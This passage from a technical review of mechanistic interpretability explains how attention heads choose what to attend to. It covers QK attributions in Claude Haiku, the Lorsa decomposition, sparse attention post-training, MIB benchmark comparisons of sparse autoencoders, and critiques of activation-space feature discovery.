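1. At the first "Sally", heads that match first names with preceding titles attend to "Aunt". They mark "Sally" as a token that follows "Aunt".
2. At the second "Aunt", another small set of heads looks for names in general and for names of aunts or uncles in particular. These heads attend to "Sally" and copy it.

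To test the second step, Kamath and colleagues picked the heads with high loadings, roughly 3 to 10% of all heads. They scaled down the aunt-or-uncle feature on "Sally" only where these heads calculate their attention scores. Haiku then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. The intervention did not change the information available for copying, so the result shows that the feature controls where the heads attend.

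Kamath and colleagues suspect that they had to alter so many heads because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they could get the same effect by altering fewer than half as many. They did not examine how position affects attention, although a text with several aunts would presumably require the model to favour the most recent one.

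In the multiple-choice example, Haiku must choose when World War II ended from 1776, 1945 and 1865, labelled A, B and C. The earlier attribution graph connected "B" in the list to "B" in the answer but did not explain why the model chose that option. QK attributions showed that the heads carrying this connection respond to "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B. The destination's bias interacts with these features, so the heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context. Features indicating that a multiple-choice answer is due strengthen this tendency.

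The researchers then suppressed the "correct answer" features on option B's tokens, either alone or while adding them to the tokens of option A or C. They report that these tests validated the mechanism. The graph does not fully explain how Haiku recognises 1945 as correct. Features for 1945 as the end of the war and for "end of World War 2" in the question both contribute, but error terms obscure other tokens' inputs.

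In a third case, the answer depends on which heads carry a connection. Kamath and colleagues found that when Haiku is asked whether a banana is yellow, some heads attend from the colour to "banana" if the two fit, and others do so if they clash. They found no clear evidence that Haiku recalls the colour of bananas and compares it with "yellow". Changing the destination's "yellow" feature to "red" for these heads shifted attention from the first group to the second and flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also help check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

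### Scores without competition

Like Franco and Crovella's 2024 method, QK attributions explain one token's score without comparing it with other tokens' scores. In the "Mary Sue" example, the column for the source bias adds the same 0.9 to every source token's score, so it has no effect on attention. If the text also named an Aunt Sally with an equally active aunt-or-uncle feature, the feature pair that contributes 4.0 could not explain why the head attends more to "Sue" than to "Sally".

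Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They can calculate every token's terms, including negative ones, but have to find important inhibitory effects by hand. The integrated gradients in ACC++ could in principle fill the gap, because they need only contributions that add up to each token's score, which feature pairs provide.

### One function spread over several heads

A complete account of one head may describe only part of a computation, because under attention superposition one function can be spread over several heads, and each head takes part in several functions. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier survey that left more than 90% of GPT-2's heads uninterpreted, and a constructed example in which two heads implement five functions.

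Their method, Lorsa, replaces each attention layer with thousands of simpler heads. Each new head $h$ reads one direction $w_v^h$ from the source tokens and writes one direction $w_o^h$:

$$z_i^h = \sum_j A_{ij}^h\,(w_v^h \cdot x_j), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{h \in \text{top } K} z_i^h\, w_o^h$$

Only the $K$ heads with the largest values of $z$ are active for each token. Training minimises the squared difference between their output and that of the original attention layer on a sample of 800 million tokens.

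| | Original heads per layer | Lorsa heads per layer | Separate sets of query and key weights | Active heads per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | about 6,000 | 96 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | about 32,000 | 256 | 128 |

The Lorsa replacement has eight times as many weights as the original layer. In tests of different starting weights, it left 11 to 12% of the output's variance unexplained. A sparse autoencoder on the same layer generally does better, but its task is easier because it reconstructs the layer's output from that same output, while Lorsa has to predict it from the layer's input.

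He et al. had a language model describe Lorsa heads and autoencoder features, then predict from the descriptions where each would be active. Across 24 comparisons, Lorsa did better in six, worse in three and about equally well in 15. Lorsa also recovered known types of head in narrower forms, such as one that performs induction only for "you". Heads 5.0 and 5.7 of Pythia-160M share that function almost equally.

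In Llama, six Lorsa heads retrieve the numbers in "36 + 62 =". For the first number, one head responds to values from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. The version He and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026 adds induction heads that work on characters within tokens.

One measure of how far functions are spread is the number of original heads needed to supply 90% of a Lorsa head's output. In Pythia-160M, about half of the Lorsa heads needed one original head, a quarter needed two and the rest needed three or more. The paper's main text gives a lower figure of about 25% for the share spread over several heads.

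Lorsa simplifies what heads copy much more than how they choose where to attend. Its query and key weights are as wide as the original heads', and groups of 64 or 128 Lorsa heads share them. Narrower weights made Lorsa much less accurate, perhaps because a function such as induction has to match many possible previous tokens. Most Lorsa heads were inactive. Early attempts to find Lorsa heads that pass information to one another failed.

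### Training the model to attend sparsely

Another approach is to change the model so that there is less attention to explain. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, add a gate to every pair of tokens in every head. The gate opens with a probability that rises with the attention score, and a closed gate sets the attention weight to exactly zero. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's loss close to a target:

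$$\min_\theta \sum_{\text{layers}} \mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{open gates}\bigr] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{loss} \le \tau$$

The loss rose slightly, from 3.48 to about 3.50 in GPT-2 and from 2.25 to about 2.29 in OLMo-7B. Only 0.22% of token pairs in GPT-2 and 0.44% in OLMo kept an open gate, so a typical head copies nothing for most tokens. A head with nothing useful to copy no longer needs an attention sink.

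When the task was to copy a sequence of letters, nine heads accounted for 90% of the sparse GPT-2's preference for the right answer, compared with 61 heads in the original model. Across several tasks, including IOI, circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

Draye and colleagues also built attribution graphs for both versions of GPT-2. For "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80% of the connection from "large" to "small" in the sparse model, compared with more than 40 in the original. Finding which heads carry a graph's connections took minutes instead of hours. However, the training changes the weights, so a small circuit in the sparse model may not exist in the original, even when both give similar answers.

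### Testing dictionaries against other methods

Aaron Mueller and others released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) in 2025 to compare ways of finding causal variables. A researcher submits a way to split activations into features and specifies which features represent a variable. The benchmark then swaps these features between two prompts and scores the result by interchange intervention accuracy.

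*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the original results and later entries. The table gives scores for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers. The learned rotation is found by distributed alignment search. A trained mask selects which coordinates or autoencoder features to swap.

| Variable | Learned rotation | Coordinates | Autoencoder features | Whole vector | Best later entry |
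|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a city | 75 | 68 | 64 | 53 | 84 |
| Country of a city | 58 | 53 | 50 | 47 | 70 |
| Language of a city | 63 | 58 | 55 | 47 | 72 |
| Carry in addition | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 | 53 |
| Position of the right option | 77 | 66 | 58 | 46 | 81 |
| Letter of the right option | 94 | 86 | 80 | 77 | 95 |

Autoencoder features scored below plain coordinates on all six variables, and did so again in Gemma-2 2B. The gap in Gemma-2 was sometimes a single point, and on three variables autoencoder features were slightly better at their best layer. They usually beat swapping the whole vector, so they isolate part of each variable.

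The score does not depend on how many features a method swaps. A mask that selects thousands of coordinates, and so does not narrow the search, can therefore score higher than a dictionary that finds most of a variable in a few features. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) controls for the number of dimensions on the same benchmark by comparing its method with a learned rotation and random subspaces of equal size.

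Both later entries in the table extend the learned rotation with nonlinear functions. They gained 8 to 12 points on the facts about cities but did not improve on the carry. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible function may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model, a possibility Sutter and colleagues had already demonstrated.

Other results suggest that the weakness is partly specific to autoencoders rather than general to unsupervised methods. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes a method that divides the activation space into regions with their own local directions. On the city facts, this method beat autoencoder features and principal components by 3 to 16 points, and beat coordinates in five of six cases. On multiple-choice questions in Gemma-2 2B, *PLOT* (2026) reports 75.6% accuracy for autoencoder features and 85.7% for principal components. The full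 learned rotation was more accurate than both.

Massive activations may explain some of the weakness. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that these activations can put up to 99.9% of the variance along one direction. Each training run reproduced this direction with a different set of features, which then ranked as the most important. On average, 47 of the top 50 features had no match in a second run, compared with 27 of 50 random features. One dictionary explained 99.96% of the variance overall but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. In affected models, between 4% and 39.5% of the top 50 features recurred between runs. This rose to between 73% and 99.5% when Delisle and Tan removed the direction before training and added it back afterwards.

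### Features of the activations, or of the model

A better autoencoder might still find the wrong features. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from Apollo Research, argues that decomposing a layer's activations in isolation tends to find "features of the activations" rather than the features the model's computations use. Activations reflect patterns in the data, and a model can preserve a pattern without using it.

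Sparsity can also favour the wrong description. Suppose a layer represents squares and circles that are each red or blue. A dictionary with separate entries for colour and shape needs two active entries per object, while one with an entry for each combination, such as "red square", needs only one. The second dictionary is sparser even if every later layer reads colour and shape separately. When more features are active at once, the separate entries can be sparser, but we still cannot tell from the activations alone which description the model uses.

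Bushnaq goes further in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* and argues that a model's features need not form a dictionary for its activations. For example, later layers could read $x$, $y$ and $x + y$ from the vector $(x, y)$. All three would be useful features, but multiplying each one's reading direction by its value and adding the results would not reconstruct the vector.

In the replies to *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, several readers agreed with the criticisms but not with the title. One pointed out that researchers can intervene on a feature to check whether the model uses it. Another argued that the features "red square" and "red circle" are still useful, because together they cover the effects of "red", and that a dictionary people can read is valuable even if it divides concepts differently from the model. The post's defenders answered that the same argument would justify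 using plain coordinates, which reproduce the activations with no error. In their view, the whole task of a decomposition is to work out the model's features from its later computations. They also said that their case was not conclusive.

QK attributions address part of this objection because they combine the dictionary with a head's weights. A pattern that the head does not read contributes nothing to the attention score, however much of the variance it explains. But splitting a feature too finely is a bigger problem for attention than for a single vector. Suppose a head attends from one red object to another, and the dictionary has ten entries for red objects of different shapes. The head's one comparison then appears as 100 feature pairs. Only one pair is active for any two objects, so the explanation of each prompt looks simple, but a researcher comparing prompts has to notice that all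 100 pairs represent the same comparison. The head's singular directions could represent that comparison with one pair.
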